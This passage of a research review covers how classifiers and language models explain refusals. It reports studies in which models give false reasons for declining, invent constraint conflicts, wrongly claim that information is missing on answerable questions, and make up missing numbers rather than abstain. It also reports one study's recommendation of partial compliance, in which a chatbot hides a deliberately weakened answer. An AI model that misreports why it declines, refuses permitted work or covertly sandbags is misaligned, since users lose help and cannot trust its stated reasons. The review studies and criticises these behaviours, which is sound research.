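where d₁ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype and d₂ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of another class. Suppose there is one measurement, with a healthy prototype at 0, an ill one at 10, and a threshold of 0.5.

| Measurement | d₁ | d₂ | r | Nearest accepted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 36 | 0.38 | 3.66 |
| −40 | 1,600 | 2,500 | 0.22 | −13.66 |

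The classifier rejects both patients, but the patient at 4 is between the two prototypes and the patient at −40 is far from both. Relative similarity is low for both, so it doesn't distinguish ambiguity from novelty. The counterfactuals partly show the difference, since one patient needs a tiny change and the other a huge one. Reporting d₁ as well would make the difference clear.

Another measure is the distance to the boundary between the classes, which here is 0.1 at 4 and 4.5 at −40. A classifier that relied on it would assign higher certainty to the patient at −40, who resembles nobody in its data.

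Artelt and colleagues tested three certainty measures on four datasets. On average, their counterfactuals changed this many features:

| Dataset | Features | Relative similarity | Distance to boundary | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 12.7 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 12.7 | 4.2 | 26.0 |
| Prenatal screening | 18 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 12.6 |
| Liver fibrosis | 12 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 11.5 |

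To test whether the counterfactuals identified the real cause, the researchers added random noise to 30% of the features and selected the inputs that the classifier rejected only because of the noise. With relative similarity, the counterfactuals included 96% to 100% of the noisy features, compared with 45% to 72% with distance to the boundary and 75% to 100% with class probability.

The figures for class probability are weak evidence, because a counterfactual that changes nearly every feature will include the noisy ones anyway. A short counterfactual may be too short to include them all. Noise in 30% of the 30 breast cancer features affects nine of them, so a counterfactual that changes only four features can include at most 44% of the noisy ones. The results for relative similarity are the most encouraging, because those counterfactuals mostly changed fewer than half of the features.

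Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, extend the idea to any classifier. Their program samples inputs close to the rejected one, records which of them the classifier also rejects, and fits a small decision tree to the results. It then computes the counterfactual from the tree. These counterfactuals changed about one feature on average and included only 4% to 50% of the noisy features.

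The tree's output can also differ from the classifier's. For one classifier on the fibrosis data, the tree reproduced the rejection only 31% of the time. When the tree doesn't reproduce a rejection, a counterfactual drawn from it can hardly explain that rejection. A simple safeguard would be to submit the changed input to the real classifier and discard the explanation if the classifier still rejects it. Neither study had human participants, so it is unknown whether specialists find such explanations useful.

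### The features that guarantee a rejection

An abductive explanation is a set of features, none of them unnecessary, whose values guarantee the rejection whatever values the other features take within their permitted ranges. In *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option*, Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues (2024) compute such explanations for classifiers that add up weighted features and reject any input whose score falls between two thresholds. Their method, a deletion filter for features, frees each feature in turn and fixes it again only if the score could then leave the rejection range. As with an IIS, the result may not be the shortest possible.

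Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, find the smallest set of features that, when fixed at their actual values, guarantees the rejection whatever values the other features take. For any set of fixed features, the highest possible score is easy to compute by adding the actual contributions of the fixed features to the largest possible contributions of the free ones. The lowest possible score uses the smallest possible contributions of the free features instead. An integer program then fixes as few features as possible while keeping both scores inside the rejection range.

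They compared this with the 2024 method on ten datasets, using logistic regression. The averages for rejected inputs on five of them were:

| Dataset | Features | Length, shortest | Length, 2024 method | Time, shortest | Time, 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 ms | 1.4 s |
| Diabetes | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Sonar signals | 60 | 39.3 | 48.8 | 5 ms | 4.6 s |
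| Spam e-mail | 57 | 44.0 | 48.9 | 6 ms | 3.8 s |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 533.0 | 573.3 | 167 ms | 65 s |

These classifiers can now explain rejections quickly, but the explanations are often too long to be useful. A reader can learn little from a list of 533 pixels, or from one that includes all eight features of a diabetes record. Fernandes and Rocha suggest that rejections tend to need longer explanations than predictions because the score must stay between two thresholds, not just on one side of a single threshold. The width of that range also matters. For the diabetes data it was only 0.08, which was too narrow to let any feature vary.

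The length of an explanation also depends on the classifier. With Rocha Filho and colleagues' support vector classifiers, explanations of rejected breast cancer cases needed about 27 of the 30 features, not 2. A long list may therefore reflect the model and its thresholds more than the patient.

Some of these averages are unreliable. The classifier rejected only three of the 231 diabetes records and three of the 41 digits. On a heart disease dataset, the "shortest" explanations averaged 6.84 features, while those of the 2024 method averaged 6.61. The shortest valid explanations can't be longer on average than other valid explanations for the same inputs, so if the inputs were the same, at least one program probably departed from the definition, perhaps through rounding.

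Fernandes and Rocha also tested Anchors, a popular method that uses samples to estimate which features matter. Its lists of features were usually much shorter, but the listed features don't guarantee the rejection, and the lists were empty for the rejected digits.

### Two rejections with the same explanation

Even a short and correct abductive explanation can leave out the reason. Suppose a classifier looks for an infection using three findings, each 1 if present and 0 if absent:

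score = 3a − 3b + 0.5c

Finding a is a strong sign of infection, finding b is a strong sign of some other cause, and finding c, a slight fever, is a weak sign of infection. The classifier predicts an infection if the score is above 1, predicts no infection if the score is below −1, and otherwise rejects the case.

A patient with all three findings scores 3 − 3 + 0.5 = 0.5. A patient with only a slight fever also scores 0.5, so the classifier rejects both. To find the shortest explanation, fix some of the findings and see how far the score can move when the others vary:

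| Findings fixed | Score range, all three findings | Score range, slight fever only |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 to 3.5 | −3 to 0.5 |
| b | −3 to 0.5 | 0 to 3.5 |
| c | −2.5 to 3.5 | −2.5 to 3.5 |
| a and b | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| a and c | 0.5 to 3.5 | −2.5 to 0.5 |
| b and c | −2.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 |

Only "a and b" keeps the score between −1 and 1, so it is the shortest explanation for both patients. But the patient with all three findings has strong evidence in both directions, while the patient with a slight fever has hardly any evidence. A doctor would probably recheck a and b for the first patient, in case one is a mistake, and look for new evidence for the second, but the feature list, though correct, doesn't help the doctor choose between these steps.

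An abductive explanation formally includes the feature values, so the complete versions are "a = 1 and b = 1" and "a = 0 and b = 0". This helps, but the doctor still has to know that a is evidence for an infection and b is evidence against it. Hardly anyone would work this out for a spam filter's 44 features.

Counterfactuals do better in this example. The patient with all three findings would get a prediction if a or b were absent, and the patient with a slight fever would get one if a or b were present. But each patient has two equally small counterfactuals that lead to opposite diagnoses. Without b, the patient with all three findings scores 3.5, which means an infection, and without a the score is −2.5, which means no infection. A program that reports only one of these counterfactuals leaves out the opposite diagnosis. If the person prefers one outcome, as a loan applicant does, the program's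 explanation may also show them which fact to hide.

### Can a program label the kind of uncertainty?

Instead of leaving the specialist to infer the kind of uncertainty, a program can try to label it. One common approach trains several models on the same task and splits their uncertainty into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual models + disagreement between them

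The models' average uncertainty is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, and their disagreement epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty here runs from 0 for a certain prediction to 1 for a 50–50 one. If two models both give an infection a probability of 50%, the total uncertainty is 1, all of it aleatoric. If one model is certain of an infection and the other is certain there is none, their average prediction is still 50% and the total is still 1, but all of it is epistemic.

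In practice the two parts are hard to separate. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested twelve methods that allow such a split on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For every method, the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.99, so a photograph that ranked high on one usually ranked high on the other. Some correlation is genuine, because ambiguous images are also underrepresented in the training data, but the researchers estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

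They reduced the correlation to 0.15 by combining two separately built estimates, one based on distance from the training data and the other on an ordinary classifier's uncertainty. The distance method was also the best at detecting unfamiliar images. But they had tuned it on the same kind of image corruption used in the test, and its advantage disappeared when they made the corruption more severe.

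Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested methods for estimating uncertainty on 13 partly artificial datasets for which they could calculate the true uncertainty. Two methods based on Gaussian processes came closest. Most methods mainly measured how much the plausible answers vary, and missed errors from the predictor's own bias, such as those of the overly simple classifier. Ten straight lines fitted to a curved boundary may agree closely and all be wrong in the same place, so low disagreement doesn't show that the model is adequate.

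Labeling the reason for a rejection more accurately may require data that records disagreement between human annotators. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between models and aleatoric uncertainty from a learned measure of ambiguity. Disagreement between models tracked the model's errors. The measure of ambiguity tracked disagreement between annotators, but only on datasets that recorded it, which a hospital's data would not do if it stored a single diagnosis per patient.

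Until such labels are more reliable, a report should include the evidence behind them.

### What to add to the feature list

The simplest addition is to report the evidence for and against each class separately. The patient with all three findings has 3.5 points for an infection and 3 against. The patient with a slight fever has 0.5 for and none against. With a linear score, this takes almost no extra computation.

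However, the totals depend on which value of a feature counts as "no evidence". Suppose half of all patients have a, half have b, and the designer measures each contribution relative to the average patient. Leaving c aside, a patient with both strong findings gets +1.5 from a and −1.5 from b, and a patient with neither gets −1.5 from a and +1.5 from b. Both now appear to have conflicting evidence. That would be reasonable if the absence of a is evidence against infection, but misleading if 0 can also mean that nobody did the test. The designer has to choose a reference value for each feature and record missing tests separately.

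The report should also give the number of similar patients in the training data and their outcomes. Suppose the hospital has records of 4 patients with all three findings and 400 with only a slight fever, and half of each group had an infection:

| | All three findings | Slight fever only |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanation | a and b | a and b |
| Evidence for an infection | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Evidence against | 3 | 0 |
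| Similar patients | 4, of whom 2 had an infection | 400, of whom 200 had an infection |
| 95% confidence interval for the infection rate | 7% to 93% | 45% to 55% |
| Useful next step | Recheck a and b, and collect similar cases | Use a different test |

If the hospital requires 76% certainty, it can make a prediction for a group only if the infection rate is at least 76% or at most 24%. For patients with only a slight fever, the interval lies entirely between those two rates, so more records of the same kind will almost certainly not help. For patients with all three findings, the true rate could be 90%, and more records could reveal it.

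Even then, the classifier might keep rejecting these patients. It adds up the scores for each finding, so as long as its scores for a alone and b alone are right, they will cancel when a and b occur together. The hospital would need a model that can treat the combination separately from a and b.

Counting similar patients is easy with three yes-or-no findings. With 30 continuous measurements, no two patients match exactly, so the count depends on how close the designer decides two patients must be to count as similar. A report that gives the count should therefore also define "similar", and preferably show a few of the matching cases so the specialist can judge whether they are alike.

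## Whether language models give the true reason for declining

A language model that declines a request usually generates its reason, such as "I don't have enough information", in the same way as any other sentence. A classifier with a reject option at least has a certainty score that someone can compare with a threshold. The language model's stated reason usually isn't based on a score, certificate or list of constraints, so it may describe the real cause of the refusal or merely a plausible one.

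### Ignorance, flawed requests and rules

A language model may decline because it lacks the knowledge, because something is wrong with the request, or because a rule forbids the answer. Each calls for a different response from the user:

| Reason | Example | What could lead to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | The score of a match played after the model's training ended | A search of recent news |
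| Missing detail | The dose of a medicine for a dog of unknown weight | The dog's weight |
| Contradictory request | Four one-hour meetings, one after another, between 1 pm and 4 pm | One meeting fewer, or a longer afternoon |
| Rule | A topic that a company has told its chatbot not to discuss | Usually nothing the user can add, though someone else may be able to help |

Declining for lack of knowledge resembles declining for insufficient data, and the four meetings are an example of conflicting constraints. Declining because of a rule is different, since the model could often produce the answer if the rule allowed it.

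Giving the wrong reason for declining wastes the user's time. Suppose a chatbot has a rule against giving drug doses, but tells a dog's owner that it needs to know the dog's weight. The owner weighs the dog, asks again and gets another refusal.

### How often models decline when they should

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer, along with others that have one, all drawn from 20 datasets. Some questions had unknown answers or false premises, some concerned recent events or matters of opinion, and others lacked details or didn't make clear what the user wanted. The researchers focused on uncertainty and left rule-based refusals to other work.

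Some of the questions were maths and science problems with the background deleted. For example, "A baker makes 40 rolls and sells 25. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" A second language model labelled whether each response declined to give a definite answer. Its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

The models were from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. How often they declined varied widely between datasets, from almost always on one set of unknowable questions to almost never on a set of medical questions. Size made little difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters declined about equally often when they should have.

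Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were worse at abstaining. The researchers compared two of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced correct abstention by 24% on average. The drop also occurred in maths and science, where this training helps most with answerable questions. The models often made up missing numbers and then solved the resulting problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

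Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in training are responsible. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Training therefore favors guessing every time. In a separate series of models saved at successive stages of training, the models abstained less often after the stage that rewarded answers a program could verify.

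A model can do well on AbstentionBench without giving the right reason for declining, because the benchmark measures only whether it declines. For example, it counts "I don't know" and "I need the dog's weight" equally as abstentions, although only the second would help the dog's owner.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model may give a definite answer because it missed the gap in the question, or in spite of having found it. To separate these cases, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, examined the written reasoning as well as the final answer. They used a language model as the judge and checked its judgements against human ones. For questions with missing information, the results were:

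| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning identifies the gap | 45.3% | 52.9% |
| Final answer declines | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| Reasoning identifies the gap, but the model answers anyway | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Reasoning never identifies the gap | 54.7% | 47.1% |

Nearly every refusal came after reasoning that had identified the gap, so the last two rows follow from the first two. When the reasoning identified a gap, the model still gave a definite answer about 60% of the time. A user who saw only that answer would not know the model had already written down a good reason to decline.

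The researchers tried three remedies. The simplest was to prompt the model to check for missing information first. The second was ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and correct refusals. The third, Judge-Then-Solve, trained the model to begin by writing a verdict, "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it wrote "unanswerable", it had to stop there and decline. The training also rewarded agreement between the verdict and the final response.

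| | DeepSeek: declines when it should | DeepSeek: correct on answerable questions | Qwen: declines when it should | Qwen: correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 18.6% | 91.8% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Prompt | 52.7% | 89.1% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 52.7% | 90.3% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 86.8% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

Without any training, the prompt did about as well as reinforcement learning. Many of the original failures were therefore not due to a lack of ability. After Judge-Then-Solve, both models declined in over 99% of the cases where their reasoning identified a gap. In nearly all the remaining failures, the reasoning missed the gap.

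However, the DeepSeek model now also declined 7.6% of the answerable questions. How much this matters depends on how often users leave out necessary information. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions lack it. At the rates in the study, the model would correctly decline about 89 and wrongly decline about 68 of the other 900. In more than 40% of its refusals, it would say information was missing when nothing was. If half of all questions lacked information, that share would be about 8%.

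The training doesn't check whether the model names the right missing fact, because the reward depends only on the verdict, the format, the length and the final response. Five people examined 200 refusals of unanswerable questions and found that the model correctly identified what was missing in all of them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't cover answerable questions that the model wrongly declined, where any claim of missing information is false.

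The same problem appears in newer models. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models abstained less reliably than 83 people who judged questions from the same benchmarks, even though the prompt included a warning that information might be missing. The people had an easier task, since they only had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable" and then explain their choice. The models usually identified the missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway. When the researchers trained four of the smaller models with a penalty for reasoning beyond that point, abstention improved by 14.7% on average.

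The rates in these studies are good evidence about small and medium-sized open models. They may be out of date for the largest models, because none of the studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026.

### Conflicting knowledge or too little of it

A model may be right to say "I don't know" either because it learned several incompatible answers from its training text or because it learned none. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method, Aspect-Based Causal Abstention, that reports these as separate outcomes.

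One of their examples is the question "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?" Language models tend to answer "Quasimodo", the character in Victor Hugo's novel, but a historical framing may bring up real people instead. The method uses such differences in four steps:

1. One copy of the model proposes several angles on the question, such as literature and history. A second copy criticises them, and together they give each angle a weight.
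2. The model answers the question several times from each angle. The program estimates how far to trust each angle, based on the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers.
3. The program turns the main answer from each angle into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then computes the average direction of these vectors, giving more influence to angles with a higher weight and more trustworthy answers.
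4. If the answers point in very different directions, the program reports a conflict. If their average is close to the vector for "I don't know", it reports insufficient knowledge. Otherwise it combines them into one answer.

The measure of disagreement is

disagreement = (α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …)

where θ is the angle between one answer and the average direction, and α is that answer's influence. Suppose the literary and historical answers are 80° apart and the limit is 30°. With equal influence, each lies 40° from the average, so the disagreement is 40° and the program reports a conflict. If the literary answer has nine times as much influence, the average moves to about 6° from it and 74° from the historical one. The disagreement is then only about 13°, so the program answers "Quasimodo" and may add the historical answer as a caveat.

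With GPT-4.1, the method declined 96.4% of the unanswerable questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to expose common misconceptions. The best competing method declined 56.0%. But on AVeriTeC, a set of factual claims to check, the method declined only 38.5% of the claims without a definite verdict, compared with 37.2% for the best competing method.

AVeriTeC also has human labels that distinguish conflicting from insufficient evidence, so the stated reason can be checked. Among the claims that the method correctly declined, it gave the wrong reason for 14.3% of those with conflicting evidence and 18.7% of those with insufficient evidence. If it declines both types equally often, only about a third of the claims without a definite verdict get a refusal with the right reason. These error rates are rough because the published percentages imply that the method correctly declined only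 about 60 claims.

Some wrong labels may come from how the method measures disagreement. If one angle produces a confident answer and another produces "I don't know", the two vectors may lie far apart. The program would then report a conflict, even though only one angle produced any knowledge. Reporting the separate answers along with the label would let the user spot this.

A "conflict" here means that the model's own answers disagree with each other, while the human labels concern published evidence. A model trained on a single source could therefore answer consistently even when the published evidence is divided.

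### Conflicts that don't exist

When an optimization solver reports that constraints conflict, someone can check by removing one and solving again. A language model can describe a conflict in equally confident language without having tested it.

Li (2025), in *Reasoning*, gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-20B 100 puzzles, each with a row of 2,048 zeros and ones. The solver goes through the row, using or skipping each digit, and tracks a value that starts at 0. Using a 1 flips the value between 0 and 1, and using a 0 leaves it unchanged. About 20 checkpoints specify what the value must be at certain positions. Li built each puzzle by choosing the moves first and recording the values they produced, so every puzzle had a solution.

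Neither DeepSeek-R1 nor GPT-OSS-20B solved any of the puzzles. Li attributes 18% of DeepSeek-R1's failures and 22% of GPT-OSS-20B's to invented constraints. In one response, DeepSeek-R1 declared a puzzle impossible because the value had to be 1 at position 200 and 0 at position 350. These checkpoints don't conflict, because using a single 1 between them flips the value.

Outright refusal was the most common failure, accounting for 42% of DeepSeek-R1's failures and 37% of GPT-OSS-20B's. In the published example, GPT-OSS-20B wrote that the puzzle requires a search through an exponentially large space. Li treats this as an honest admission and offers a proof that the puzzle is computationally hard, but the proof is wrong. A solver can finish in one pass through the row by skipping every digit unless the next checkpoint requires a different value, in which case it uses one 1 before reaching the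 checkpoint. GPT-OSS-20B may well have been unable to solve the puzzle, but the reason it gave was false, and a user who believed it would give up on a problem that a few lines of code can solve.

This is weak evidence about how often models invent conflicts, because it covers two models and one artificial puzzle, and Li's category also seems to include responses in which the model lost track of the calculation. It does show that a model can confidently give a specific but false reason for declining. Checking the constraints with a solver would have exposed the error immediately.

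### Testing whether a stated reason matters

By the standard used for safe learners, a reason is true if fixing the stated problem would have changed the outcome. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) applied nearly the same test to language models. Each "candidate" was an answer option in a quiz question and had a short profile. A model chose an option, then named one it had ruled out and what was missing from that option's profile.

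In about 32% of the specific rejections, the stated reason was false because the profile contained the fact that the model had described as missing. Anyone with the profile could have caught these errors without running the model again.

When a model's reason matched the profile, Rastogi added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked the question again. As a control, he instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile. He also tried both sentences in the profile of an option the model had not mentioned. He ran the models in a mode that always gives the same response to the same input, so any change in the choice had to come from the added text.

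In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to choose which of two films had the director who died later. It rejected *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about that death, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead did not have this effect.

The stated reason therefore affected the choice, but it was a poor reason because *The Hole in the Wall* was not one of the two films in the question. The model should have rejected it whatever its profile contained. The test can show that a reason influenced a decision, but not whether the decision was sound.

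The overall results were mixed:

| Models | Options per question | Questions | Did the missing fact change choices more than the irrelevant sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | 4 | 387 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-14B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4 | 314 | No clear difference |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | 6 | 563 | No clear difference |

The odds ratio in the first row was 3.57. When only one of the two sentences made the model switch to the rejected option, it was the missing fact about three and a half times as often as the irrelevant sentence. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.54 to 8.26, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A modest effect could have gone undetected in the other two rows, so they don't show that stated reasons have no influence.

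With six options, the irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected option's profile than when Rastogi added it to an unmentioned option's. Simply adding text about the rejected option could therefore make the model choose it. Without the control, the test would have counted some of these switches as evidence that the stated reason was genuine.

The same design would work for refusals. If a model declines to calculate a dog's dose and gives the missing weight as the reason, a tester can add the weight in one trial and the dog's name in another. If the model answers only when the weight is added, the stated reason was probably real. If it declines in both trials, something else caused the refusal, possibly a rule. For a contradictory request, the tester can remove one of the requirements cited in the refusal. Testing whether a rule caused the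 refusal is harder for outsiders, because usually only the developer can switch the rule off.

### What developers ask their models to tell users

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including when they decline. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one normally takes priority.

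This ranking resolves many conflicts that would leave an optimization solver with no solution, because it determines which requirement the model should drop. If two of OpenAI's highest-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction, much as a Seldonian learner does when it returns "No Solution Found".

Under the document, a model that can't carry out an instruction should say so and then follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if it can't proceed. Privileged information, such as a developer's confidential instructions, is an exception. But when a higher-ranking instruction overrides a lower one, the model should typically just ignore the lower one. That rule alone doesn't ensure that users learn why they didn't get what they asked for.

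Users often can't check the stated reason against the model's reasoning either. According to the same document, some OpenAI models write hidden reasoning that users can see only as a summary, if at all. OpenAI can therefore compare the reasoning with the final answer, as Gu and colleagues did, but most of its customers can't.

OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a version organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. On that reading, a model should not claim ignorance when it refuses because of a rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version and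 its predecessor "philosophically and practically similar", so the request to be explicit has probably survived in some form.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, asks Claude to be open about declining but doesn't always require it to give its reasons. Claude should not present a deliberately weakened answer as its best work. When a business limits what Claude may discuss, Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. BISI's *Claude's New Constitution* highlights another passage, which describes Claude as a "conscientious objector" that may refuse harmful requests even from Anthropic. The comparison fits the rule about weakened answers, since a conscientious objector refuses openly instead of pretending to cooperate.

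These documents describe what the companies want, and their models may behave differently. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October update, notes that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully follow the new version.

### Withholding a reason and giving a false one

The case for withholding a reason is that a detailed explanation of a safety rule could help someone with harmful aims get around it. This can justify leaving details out, but it doesn't justify replacing them with something false. Suppose a rule prevents a model from answering. It could respond in three ways:

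| Response | What the user learns | What the user is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| "A rule against giving doses prevents me from answering." | The actual reason | Ask a vet |
| "I can't help with this, and I can't explain why." | The model won't answer | Look for help elsewhere |
| "I don't have enough information to answer." | Something false | Add details and try again |

The second response reveals no more about the rule's details than the third. The third does hide that a rule exists, but this helps little when the developer has already published its main rules. The third response also does harm beyond one conversation. If a model sometimes claims ignorance to hide a rule, users can no longer trust it when it really doesn't know. A developer who counts the stated reasons for refusals may also spend money on training data to fill gaps in knowledge that don't exist.

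A ban on deliberate falsehood would not prevent every false reason, because a model can follow every rule about honesty and still make mistakes. The invented conflicts in Li's puzzles and the nonexistent gaps in Rastogi's profiles look like such mistakes. Users may also be more satisfied with a refusal that includes a specific reason, even a wrong one, so their approval can't replace checking whether the reason is true.

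When a separate filter blocks a request, the reason doesn't have to come from the model's text. The software can record that the filter was responsible and tell the user that a rule applied, without revealing what triggered it. If the model itself declines, the developer has no such record and has to test whether the model's stated reason is the real one.

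## How people respond to a refusal that gives a reason

A true reason is useful only if it leads people to do the right thing next, such as collecting records, relaxing a requirement or looking for help elsewhere. Few experiments on refusals measure whether it does. Most measure how satisfied people are, and people can be satisfied with a false reason.

### Wrong answers and refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with responses that appeared to come from a live AI system but had all been prepared in advance. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, and included whether tap water is safe to drink and what happens if you swallow gum. Some responses were correct, some were hallucinations (plausible but false answers), and some were refusals such as "I am unable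 to answer that question."

The researchers divided the participants into five groups of about 120. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw 2 in 18, and two saw 4 in 18. At each of these rates, one group got bare refusals and the other got refusals with a reason. The reason was either that the system "couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or that it "found conflicting information". Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5:

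| Group | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| 2 refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| 2 refusals, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 4 refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| 4 refusals, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them by 0.68 points (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.90). When they were frequent, the increase was only 0.18, and the interval of −0.04 to 0.39 includes zero. The two effects differ significantly, so the benefit did shrink. Frequent refusals may be too annoying for a reason to help. But people in that group also read each stock phrase twice, and a reason written for the particular question might have kept more of its benefit.

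Even refusals that gave a reason scored more than a point lower than wrong answers. Participants could partly tell which answers were wrong, rating the accuracy of wrong answers at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for correct ones. But 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so many people were probably unsure. The averages therefore don't show that people prefer an answer they know to be false. The survey question, "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?", also put refusals at a disadvantage, because a refusal contains no answer to be satisfied with.

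The refusals didn't make participants trust the remaining answers more. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people don't see refusals as a sign of a careful system. In this experiment, participants were right not to trust the remaining answers more, because half of those answers were wrong in every group.

Ratings of the system as a whole did not differ significantly between the groups, except among people who strongly dislike uncertainty. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others, and they also saw less difference in accuracy between correct and wrong answers. The users who most want a system that always answers may therefore be the most easily misled by it.

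### Does it matter which reason people get?

Nahar and colleagues compared the two reasons and report no difference in any outcome. They give no figures for this comparison, so it is unclear how large a difference they could have missed. If people respond equally well to either reason, they may be reacting to being given a reason and paying little attention to what it is. Yet someone told that information is missing should look for another source, while someone told that sources conflict should work out which one to trust.

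The reasons in the experiment were also made up. The researchers rotated them across questions regardless of the evidence on the topic, so the same question could come with either reason. Giving an invented reason still raised satisfaction by 0.68 points.

### Refusals on safety grounds

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied refusals based on a rule. Each of 480 participants made eight requests to chatbots, for 3,840 rated responses in total. The researchers gave participants a motive for each request. Someone asking how to start a fire without matches, for example, was either preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence. For half the participants, the chatbots refused the harmful requests and fully answered the harmless ones. For the other half, they did the reverse.

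There were four ways of refusing. A direct refusal gave no reason, an explained refusal gave one, and a redirection offered related help. In partial compliance, the chatbot gave a vague, general response without revealing that it was holding anything back. The table shows the average rating of a full answer on a seven-point scale, and how far each kind of refusal moved it:

| Response | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration |
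|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.38 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.42 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −3.08 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.79 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −3.68 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

Adding a reason to a direct refusal raised satisfaction by 0.77 points and transparency by 1.53. But partial compliance did better on every measure, including transparency, although it is the only one of the four strategies that hides the refusal. Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a way to keep users both safe and satisfied.

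That recommendation doesn't account for what users need to know. A camper who gets a vague reply about fire-lighting may conclude that the chatbot has no more information, or that none exists. After an open refusal, the camper would at least know to look elsewhere. Partial compliance also comes close to passing off a deliberately weakened answer as the chatbot's best work, which Anthropic's rules for Claude forbid.

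The chatbot's style of response also explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the response, while the motive behind the request explained almost none. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that a refusal was justified.

### How models word their refusals

Current models rarely soften a refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 language models, which refused 77% of the time. They used GPT-5.5 to classify the wording of the refusals, after checking a sample of its labels against human ones. About 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules and 1% said the model was unable to help. Most of the refusals without a reason came from three older models.

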